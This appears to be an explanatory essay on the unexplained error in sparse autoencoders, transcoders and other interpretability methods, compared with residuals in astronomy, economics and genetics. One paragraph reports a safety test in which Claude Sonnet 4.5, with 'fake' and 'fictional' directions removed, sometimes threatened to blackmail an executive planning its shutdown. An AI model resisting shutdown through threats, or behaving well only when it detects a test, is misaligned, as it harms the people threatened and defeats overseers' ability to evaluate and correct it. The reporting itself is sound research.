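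The best evidence that rare features explain some of the error is that SAEs improve so much when researchers train them on medicine, chemistry or Russian. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, and when some features were much more common than others, SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. If rare features explained all of the error, it should approach zero as dictionaries grow, but the fitted curve for Gemma levels off at 0.186. This is not conclusive, because with a long tail of ever rarer features, the error would shrink so slowly that it could appear to level off over the sizes tested.

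Dense structure would explain the constant directly. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that their error curves needed a constant too, and suggested that activations include something like noise. Shi and colleagues report that Gao's team supported this by training SAEs on pure noise. Doubling the dictionary reduced the error on noise by only about 3%, compared with about 16% on GPT-2's activations. Enlarging an SAE's dictionary would therefore do little to reduce its error on a noise-like part of an activation. But a dense part can still be useful to the model. The dominant direction of the massive activations is dense, and the model uses it to steer its attention. Giving that direction its own component reduced the remaining error only slightly in models other than Qwen, so any other dense structure must be spread over more directions.

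Some concepts also seem to lie on curves. In several models, researchers have found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE represents each by the nearest of its evenly spaced features. With 12 features the FVU is 2.3%, and with 24 it is 0.6%. The error never reaches zero, although two coordinates would describe the circle exactly. Training can therefore keep adding features to a shape the SAE has already nearly captured. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show with a theoretical model that this can leave an SAE with far fewer distinct concepts than its dictionary has room for, but they leave open whether it happens in real SAEs.

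Limits of fitting can produce a large error even when none of the other causes is present, which makes them the hardest cause to dismiss. In the simplest test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), all 3,200 true features were straight directions and equally common, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 features and the correct number active. Three of the four SAE designs still failed. They explained about 67% of the variance, and one matched only 3 of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. In real activations, features are related to one another, and nobody has a list of the true ones to check against.

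The dictionary with the lower FVU may not be the better one. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared a trained SAE with one that used the true features of artificial data. When both could activate fewer features than the data contained, the trained SAE had the lower error, although its features were mixtures that bore little resemblance to the true ones. Much as in omitted-variable bias, each active feature takes on part of the effect of those left out, which improves the fit but makes the features less accurate.

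## What the left-out part does to a language model's behaviour

Researchers measure how much an SAE's errors affect a language model by replacing the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, letting the model finish its computation, and comparing its next-token prediction with the original one. The SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) does not measure this effect, because a small error can change the model's output more than a large one.

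For a small error, the change in any one output score is roughly

change in score = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the numbers in the error, and each g is the change in the score per unit of that number. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with g₁ = 5 and g₂ = 0.1. The errors (1, 0) and (0, 1) add equally to the FVU, but (1, 0) changes the score by 5 and (0, 1) changes it by only 0.1.

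### Errors of equal size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 with random errors of the same size. He replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and then with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. Reconstructions are shorter vectors than the originals, but he checked that this did not fully explain the difference. The SAEs' errors seemed to lie in directions that had an unusually large effect on the model's predictions.

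Later that year Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim replied that the baseline was unrealistic. GPT-2's activations vary more in some directions than others, but a random point doesn't reflect this, so most of its error lies in directions the model hardly uses. They instead drew random changes with the same averages and correlations as real activations. Against this baseline, the SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect. Their reply removes the evidence that SAE errors are especially harmful, but it confirms that two errors of equal size can affect the output very differently.

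### Circuit tracing

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. An SAE describes the activation at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates its output, like an SAE, as a sum of a few features, so researchers can trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones.

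Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

strengths at layer j = σ(W_enc × activation at layer j)

imitated MLP output at layer k = sum over all layers j up to k of W_dec(j→k) × strengths at layer j

The largest version for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

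The researchers then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's imitation. This replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. These cases were harder than ordinary text, because they included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, an average error of 11.5% per layer had a large effect on the output. Errors compound because each layer's features are computed from an activation that the errors of earlier layers have changed.

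To study a single prompt, the researchers made a version of the model that matches the original exactly. They calculated the transcoder's error at every layer and token and added it back as a fixed quantity. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They drew the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Arrows show how much each node contributes to another, and these contributions sum to the receiving node's total input. If a feature receives 3 from an earlier feature, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node, its total input is 6, and the third that comes from the error node is unexplained.

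Arrows lead out of error nodes but never into them, so tracing stops there. In one example, the model refused a request for malware that had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt but could not trace what had activated them.

The exact match is no evidence that the graph has the right mechanism. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error nodes would contain the entire output of every MLP. The discrepancy term in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation can similarly make up any difference.

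### Checking the graph against the model

To get evidence about the mechanism, researchers have to change something in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct, but the last digit changed as though the model had added 9 and 9.

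The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The researchers also made the same changes in the real model and in the version built for the prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the squared difference between them was about 40% of the effect's size, and it grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

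Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The table gives both scores for one example prompt, with the cross-layer transcoder and with a set of ordinary transcoders that each imitate one layer.

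| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Such similar completeness scores can lead to such different replacement scores because the losses compound with each step. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at each step, 0.8² = 64% of the influence is traceable over two steps. With 78% at each step, only 0.78⁴ = 37% is traceable over four. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

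However, shorter paths may not be more accurate. In an analogy about capital cities, the ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder assigned them all to the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but if the real model strengthens the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the graph omits that process.

The scores also measure only what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model did this through attention, which the method fixes in advance. No error node represents the omission, so a graph can have a high completeness score and still miss the most important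 step.

The researchers usually remove the less influential nodes to make a graph readable, which leaves out still more. They count the removed nodes as errors when they recalculate the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default setting reduced it to 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

### Error nodes in a grammar task

A team at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, tried to find out what error nodes contain. They used a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues that builds circuits from SAE features at each layer and treats the reconstruction errors as extra nodes. They applied it to how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls".

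A circuit here is a set of nodes that should be enough to perform the task. To test one, researchers replace every other node with its average value and see whether the model still prefers the correct verb. The score is the model's preference for the correct form over the wrong one, and

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than using average values everywhere. The measure is unstable when the full model has hardly any preference. If the full model scores 0.5, the empty circuit 0.4 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.4) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 5.

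The team found many such extreme values. They kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 examples in which the full model scored above 4. For a circuit of about a thousand nodes, average faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, so even the lower average is not typical of individual sentences.

Next they replaced the error nodes at the last word with their average values in every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. If the errors mattered only because they helped to compute a particular feature, restoring that feature should bring faithfulness back up. The team had expected a single layer-18 feature for plural subjects to be enough. It was not, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to around 0.8. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 made little difference.

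The team hypothesised that the model builds these features gradually over many layers. An SAE trained on one layer would capture the finished feature but not the partial results, which would end up in the error. The experiment's result is consistent with this, but it would have been the same if the errors contained ordinary features that the SAEs had missed. The team thought that less likely, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. They tried to train a single dictionary on several layers at once to look for the partial results, but it did not reconstruct the activations well enough.

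A reader suggested a more mundane explanation for the results. Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces the nonlinear part of its error. If so, removing the error nodes might do damage simply by giving later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. The team answered that when they replaced an error node's value with its value from a sentence with the other kind of subject, the model shifted towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain some information about the sentence. The reader agreed that this weakened the objection, though both explanations could be partly right. Restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would help to decide.

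### Circuits that differ between examples

The same model's SAEs miss much more in some layers than in others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured the FVU on prompts from six tasks, including addition and science questions. It ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22 of 26.

They also asked whether the explained part gives one account of each task. For every prompt, they defined the circuit as the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer. A task's circuit is the set of units that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit instead of another task's, divided by its original accuracy. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

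| Units in the circuit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLPs and attention heads | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |
| Single neurons in the MLPs | 9.4% | 29.7% |

Circuits made of large components are almost the same for every prompt, but they are no more important to their own task than to other tasks. Circuits made of SAE features are specific to their task but mostly change from prompt to prompt.

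One of the tasks shows how misleading a shared circuit can be. The model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something away, and must name the recipient. Removing the 256 features that most prompts had in common left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most influential features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence's template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A single circuit for verb agreement could fail on half of the sentences for a similar reason, even if error nodes played no part.

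These experiments do not measure what the reconstruction errors contribute, because the researchers left the errors at their original values whenever they removed features. The model could still use any information in the errors.

### Training an SAE on the change between layers

Since variance is a poor guide to an error's effect, an SAE that explains less of it could still preserve the output better. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found a case of this by training SAEs on residuals. Much of a layer's activation simply carries information forward from earlier layers, and separate SAEs learn that information again each time. The researchers instead removed what the previous chosen layer could predict:

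residual = later activation − (A × earlier activation + c)

They fitted the matrix A and the vector c by linear regression, then trained the later SAE on the residual. They rebuilt the later activation by applying the same formula to the reconstructed earlier activation and adding the SAE's output.

In Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the residualised SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance at the four chosen layers, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But when each SAE received the original model's activations, the residualised ones always preserved the model's predictions better, as measured by cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, so lower is better. With 320 active features, cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

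A more demanding test replaces several layers in one run, so each SAE's input contains the errors of the SAEs before it. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised cross-entropy by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74–1.09 with residualised ones. Even a rise of 0.74 means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about half, so residualised SAEs still seriously degrade the model's predictions.

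Poduval and colleagues argue that their SAEs use less of their capacity for information the model merely passes along and more for information the next layers use. Subtracting the prediction probably also helps by removing much of the error inherited from earlier replacements, so each SAE receives an input more like those it trained on. The comparison with ordinary SAEs is not quite equal, because a rebuilt activation at the fourth layer includes features passed on from the first three and can therefore contain more features than an ordinary SAE with the same limit could provide.

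The advantage also has exceptions. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in the demanding test when very few features could be active. They were usually better, too, at removing an irrelevant attribute from a classifier without harming its performance on its main task.

### A small part that the model can report

The clearest case of a small share of variance with a large effect comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. They looked for the part of Claude's activations that affects what the model might say, now or later. For each layer they calculated

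J = average of (change in the final activation ÷ change in this layer's activation)

over a thousand texts. J is a matrix, because every number in one activation can affect every number in the other. Combining it with the model's last step, which turns the final activation into scores for tokens, gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. The researchers call the part of an activation that a few of these directions can reproduce, usually 25 at most, the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

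In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "Soccer" was prominent. When they swapped it for "Rugby", the model named rugby. To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest, they split the vector representing a concept into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically had only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then rescaled both parts to the same size and swapped concepts using each part separately. The J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

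This difference arises partly because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on future words. Their results on reasoning are stronger evidence. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts with a similar unspoken step, swapping the J-space part of the concept produced the new answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the concept's J-space part from changing, so most of the effect of swapping the rest had passed through the J-space.

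The other 90% of the variance also affects the model's behaviour. When the model read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it name the wrong language and choose Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements, but accuracy on problems with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Performance on mathematics fell less when the model could write out its working.

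An explanation could therefore reproduce 90% of the variance and still miss the part that matters most for some behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in its J-space. When the directions for those words were removed, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the test may have depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged.

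The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and exchanges worked poorly for number words. The model might process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions the method does not find.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including researchers on AI consciousness from Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings in an open-weight model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory behind the paper's title, that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues call the work a landmark but point out important differences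 from the brain. The J-space can hold about 25 words at once, though many of them may describe the same idea, while human working memory holds three or four items. In the brain, information also enters the workspace suddenly or not at all. The first draft did not show this for Claude, and later experiments with ambiguous inputs supported it only in part.

Dehaene and colleagues also note that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result. Researchers used circuit tracing to find the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of 36 + 59, and asking the model would probably not have revealed them.

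## Which techniques carry over to neural networks

The table compares the main cases so far. For height, the residual is the gap between the heritability estimated from family studies and the share that known genetic variants explained.

| Case | Baseline | Residual | Proposed cause | Independent check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus, 1845 | Newton's law and the known planets | 110 arcseconds | Unseen planet | Telescope search | Neptune, close to the predicted direction |
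| Mercury | Newton's law and the known planets | 43 arcseconds a century | Vulcan, dust or a new law | Orbits of other planets | New law of gravity |
| Pioneer spacecraft | Calculated orbit | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² | New law or recoil from heat | Blueprints and temperature readings | Heat |
| Muon | Standard Model prediction of 2020 | 251 × 10⁻¹¹ | New particles or wrong collider data | Lattice QCD | Gap closed, but collider experiments still disagree |
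| Money demand, 1976 | Goldfeld's equation | 9.8% of M1 | Risk of holding bonds | Later data | New equation failed, cause still unclear |
| American growth, 1909–49 | Capital per hour of work | 87.5% of the rise in output per hour | Technical change or mismeasured inputs | Separate evidence for each correction | Partly explained |
| Value stocks | Capital asset pricing model | Returns above the prediction | Omitted risk or mispricing | Returns after publication | Still disputed |
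| Height | Variants known in 2008 | About 75 points of heritability | Rare variants and small effects | Whole-genome sequencing | Most of the gap filled |
| Kidney samples | Age | Patterns shared by many genes | Unrecorded variable | Withheld tissue records | Pattern matched tissue type |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | SAE with 16,384 features | 31% of variance | Missing features, dense structure or the SAE itself | New SAEs and changes to the network | Partly explained |

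A technique carries over to neural networks if they meet its requirements. Researchers can collect almost unlimited data from a network and can record and change every number inside it. But they have no trusted theory of what those numbers represent, while Le Verrier had a trusted law for the motions of planets.

### Testing errors for structure

Tests for structure in a model's errors carry over directly to neural networks. Economists tested money-demand equations using only the inputs, the errors and their order in time, and researchers have all of these for a network. Engels and colleagues used a network's activations to predict about half of the variance in sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors.

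The amount of data changes how to read such tests. With a million independent observations, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero, but it explains only 0.01% of the variance. Almost any pattern will be statistically significant, so it is more useful to measure how much of the error a formula can predict on new text. That text should come from different passages, because neighbouring tokens are often alike.

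Statisticians have suggested a similar measure for circuits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that researchers do not agree on how to judge whether an explanation of a network is complete. It suggests defining the "variance explained" by a circuit, as in regression, and developing corrections for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of neurons. A standard score would make circuits easier to compare, but it should measure the effect on the network's output, because a small share of an activation's variance can strongly affect that output.

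### Factor analysis of errors

Surrogate variable analysis needs many outcomes that share hidden causes. An activation has thousands of numbers that all depend on the same text, so researchers can look for shared patterns in their errors in much the same way. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) uses such patterns to extend an SAE during training:

1. Take a direction found in the reconstruction errors.
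2. Look for an existing feature that points the same way, and reuse it if it also reduces the error on separate validation data.
3. If no feature qualifies, assign the direction to an unused entry in the dictionary, with a threshold that keeps the new feature suitably rare.
4. Continue training with the new feature included.

Without step 2, the dictionary could fill up with near-copies of features it already has.

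Naming a new feature is as hard as naming the result was for gene expression. Researchers can read the passages in which the feature is active, whereas geneticists have only a list of 13 numbers per sample, but a feature can still mix several concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that when an SAE can activate too few features, it adds positively correlated concepts to a feature's direction and subtracts negatively correlated ones. A feature for snow might then include some of the direction for winter and the reverse of the direction for beaches. Someone reading the passages where it is most active would probably label it "snow" and not notice the rest.

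Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are still well suited to finding concepts nobody has specified in advance. They are less useful for detecting a concept researchers already have in mind. In 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the original activations. This is as expected, since SAE features cannot contain more information than the activations, and they lose whatever is in the reconstruction error. SAEs have done better at open questions, such as which concepts predict how much attention a news headline will get. Gene expression researchers similarly use surrogate variables to find causes they had not listed.

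### Inferring a cause from the errors

Le Verrier could calculate how a planet of any mass and position would disturb Uranus, then look for the values that matched the residuals. To do the same for a missing feature, researchers would need to know how it would show up in the errors.

In one respect, neural network researchers have a better law than Newton's, because they know every weight in the network and can calculate every activation exactly. But the weights relate numbers, not concepts. A theory of concepts would have to describe how networks arrange features and how features combine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many organisations, lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current ways of dividing up a network as one of the field's open problems.

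Even the basic account of superposition is changing. Researchers usually treat the overlap between features as noise that a network has to suppress. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists of which common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The rebuilt value for a word depends on its own strength and on its overlap with the other words present:

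rebuilt value = threshold function of (own weight × own strength + sum of overlap × other word's strength + constant)

Suppose "Christmas" has a weight of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.4 with "December". If both words are present with a strength of 1, the terms for "Christmas" add up to the correct value, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The overlap helps because the two words often occur together. If only "December" is present, "Christmas" wrongly gets 0.4, which the constant and the threshold can remove.

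The networks used this arrangement mainly when they had little room or when training penalised large weights. The arrangement also placed the months in a circle, as researchers have found in real language models. An inverse calculation based on unrelated features would therefore test for the wrong pattern in the errors.

Le Verrier could also subtract the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn because gravitational forces add. The effects of a neural network's features don't always add. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that changing one feature can alter the influence of others that point in a similar direction. Mill's method of residues can fail in such cases, as it does for fertiliser and irrigation, whose effects also interact.

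### A ladder of estimates for a network

Geneticists narrowed down missing heritability by comparing estimates that each included more of the genome than the last. Researchers can make a similar series of estimates for a neural network. The figures in this table are invented.

| Estimate | What it includes | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled features | SAE features with a description that researchers have tested | 50% |
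| All features | The SAE's whole reconstruction | 75% |
| All features plus a linear map | The reconstruction and the best linear prediction of its error | 87% |
| The activation itself | Everything | 100% |

The gap between 50% and 75% consists of features that the SAE has found but nobody can yet describe. Like "hiding heritability", it should shrink with more work of the same kind, unless some of the features are mixtures with no good description.

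The 12 points between 75% and 87% are error that a linear map can predict from the activation. If the conjecture of Engels and colleagues is right, this error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and a larger dictionary or narrower training text might recover some of it. But about 6 of the 12 points could come from the arithmetic alone, because with an FVU of 25% a linear map may predict a quarter of the error anyway.

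The last 13 points are the nonlinear error, which is the part of the error that a linear map can't predict from the activation. It equals the part of the reconstruction that the map can't predict, with the sign reversed, because the error is the activation minus the reconstruction and a linear map can predict the activation perfectly from itself. The SAE may have created this part by giving features the wrong strengths. Missing features could also contribute, if they overlap so much with other features that no linear map can separate them.

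Neural network researchers have an advantage over geneticists here because their total is 100% by definition, while twin and pedigree studies give different totals for heritability. The disadvantage is that the linear map only divides the SAE's error into a part it can predict and a part it can't, which by itself explains neither. The map's input is the activation, so it would score 100% if its target were the activation instead of the error.

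The comparison also needs a lowest baseline, the score that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could get without learning the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measured this on Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary SAE with 160 active features explained 85% of the variance. A version with fixed random directions, which could learn only when to use each one, still explained 58%. A third version, which could move each direction a limited distance from its random starting point, explained 79%.

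Descriptions were almost as easy to find for the partly random SAEs, with interpretability scores of 0.87 compared with 0.90. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. SAEs with completely random directions also did clearly worse at changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone, scoring about 0.6 compared with more than 0.7. Even so, a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature belongs in the first row.

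An SAE can also explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features. In the same researchers' artificial data with rare and common features, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%.

### Controls from random networks

Finance researchers had to allow for the hundreds of factors that others had tested on the same stock returns. A language model has far more places to look, so some findings will arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to depend on the emotions in the photographs.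 The researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of places at once.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model from Google. They replaced all its weights with random numbers and gave it 300 film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) also told positive from negative reviews better than chance. Méloux and colleagues cite other studies in which feature attribution, SAEs and circuit discovery gave plausible explanations of random networks.

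Their proposed control is to apply the same method to many random versions of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass the usual 5% threshold. The researchers tried this test on three kinds of probe.

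| Information | Network | Result against 20 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a place | Pythia-160M | Last layers clearly better |

Every layer of BERT had seemed to contain information about the reviews when the baseline was random guessing. The new result shows only that training had not made this information significantly easier for a probe to read. The information may still be there, because even a network with random weights produces different activations for "terrible" and "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference.

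Twenty random networks are too few for a strict search across BERT's 12 layers. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.0042, which is possible only with at least 239 random networks.

Comparing trained networks with random ones can also show whether a measure detects what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on several randomised versions. A second language model tried to describe each feature and then recognise where it was active. In many settings, features from random and trained networks scored about the same. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a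 consistent representation.

Another measure, the variety of tokens that activate a feature, did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features from later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "bank", for example, is easy to describe but is not evidence that the network has learned anything about money.

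A completely random network is a weak control, and Méloux and colleagues call removing the false findings it exposes "a very low bar for interpretability". More demanding controls change only one thing at a time. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two to test whether a direction in activation space carries a particular piece of information. One shuffles the labels and repeats the whole analysis to check whether the procedure alone could produce the effect. The other uses random directions with the same correlations as real activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did for SAE errors, to check whether any typical direction would have the same effect.

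Comparisons between discovered and random circuits also need to account for circuit size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour disagree about which layers are responsible. Overall, the discovered circuits seemed less consistent than random ones, with disagreement in 73% of pairs compared with 68%. But large random circuits include a piece of every component, so they always lead to the same conclusion. With circuit size held fixed, the discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, though they still disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

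### Scientific regret minimisation

Neural networks can also help researchers study residuals in other sciences. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) note that a theory's biggest errors in a large data set may be mostly noise. They propose training a neural network on the same data and comparing the theory's predictions with the network's rather than with the raw data. This method ignores unavoidable errors and focuses on those that a better predictor avoided, which they call regret.

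Let f be the true pattern, g the simple theory's prediction and n the network's prediction. The residuals from the data have an average square of

average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise

while the gaps between the network and the theory have an average square of

average of (f − g)² + average of (n − f)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(n − f)

The gaps are a better guide when the last two terms add up to less than the noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.04, the network's average squared error is 0.01, and the network's errors are unrelated to the theory's. Comparing the theory with the network overstates the theory's average squared error by 0.01, while comparing it with the data overstates it by 0.04. The network needs a lot of data to become this accurate. The researchers' rule of thumb was that the data set was large enough once the network predicted better than the theory.

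They tested the method on 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should kill. Their theory gave each kind of person or animal a value, and added penalties for swerving and for crossing the road illegally. The theory's largest error came from a dilemma with four people in the car's path and a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network predicted 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, the actual share ranged from 11.3% to 25.5%.

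Agrawal and colleagues treated that result as noise. With 649 people, chance would normally shift the share by only one or two percentage points, so a recording fault seems more likely. Either way, changing the theory to fit this result would have been a mistake.

The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more informative. They came from dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one of these, the theory predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The theory's two penalties had outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, fitted the theory again and looked for the next gaps. After four rounds, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%,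 matching the network's, and every term still had a clear meaning.

They then ran new experiments with preregistered predictions to test three of the patterns they had found. For example, when choosing whether to save a person or a dog, participants saved criminals 11–28% less often than they saved other people. These tests matter because the researchers had chosen the patterns after seeing the data.

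The method previously required millions of responses to the experiment being studied. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement with Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They used it to study how people choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of different reliability.

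Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the theory that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The theory scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. In all the choices that only Centaur predicted well, people picked a product that had fewer positive ratings but was approved by a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which improved the score to 71.7.

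Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, had a language model revise the theory as well. The language model started from three standard theories. Five times in each run, it received the choices that Centaur predicted better than the theory did, and rewrote the theory's code. The average final score was 80.7, and the best run reached 71.7. The best of some thirty runs will be partly due to luck, so the average is a fairer measure of the method's performance.

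Comparing a theory with a network can reveal only what the network has learned. If both miss the same thing, the comparison won't show a gap, and if a fault affects much of the data, the network may learn the fault. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that mechanisms found inside a model should suggest hypotheses about the outside world, which researchers in the relevant field still have to test independently.

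When the system being studied is a neural network, its activations have practically no noise to remove. The idea is still useful for separating predictable errors from the rest, as the linear map does in the ladder.

### Exact reruns and adjustable residuals

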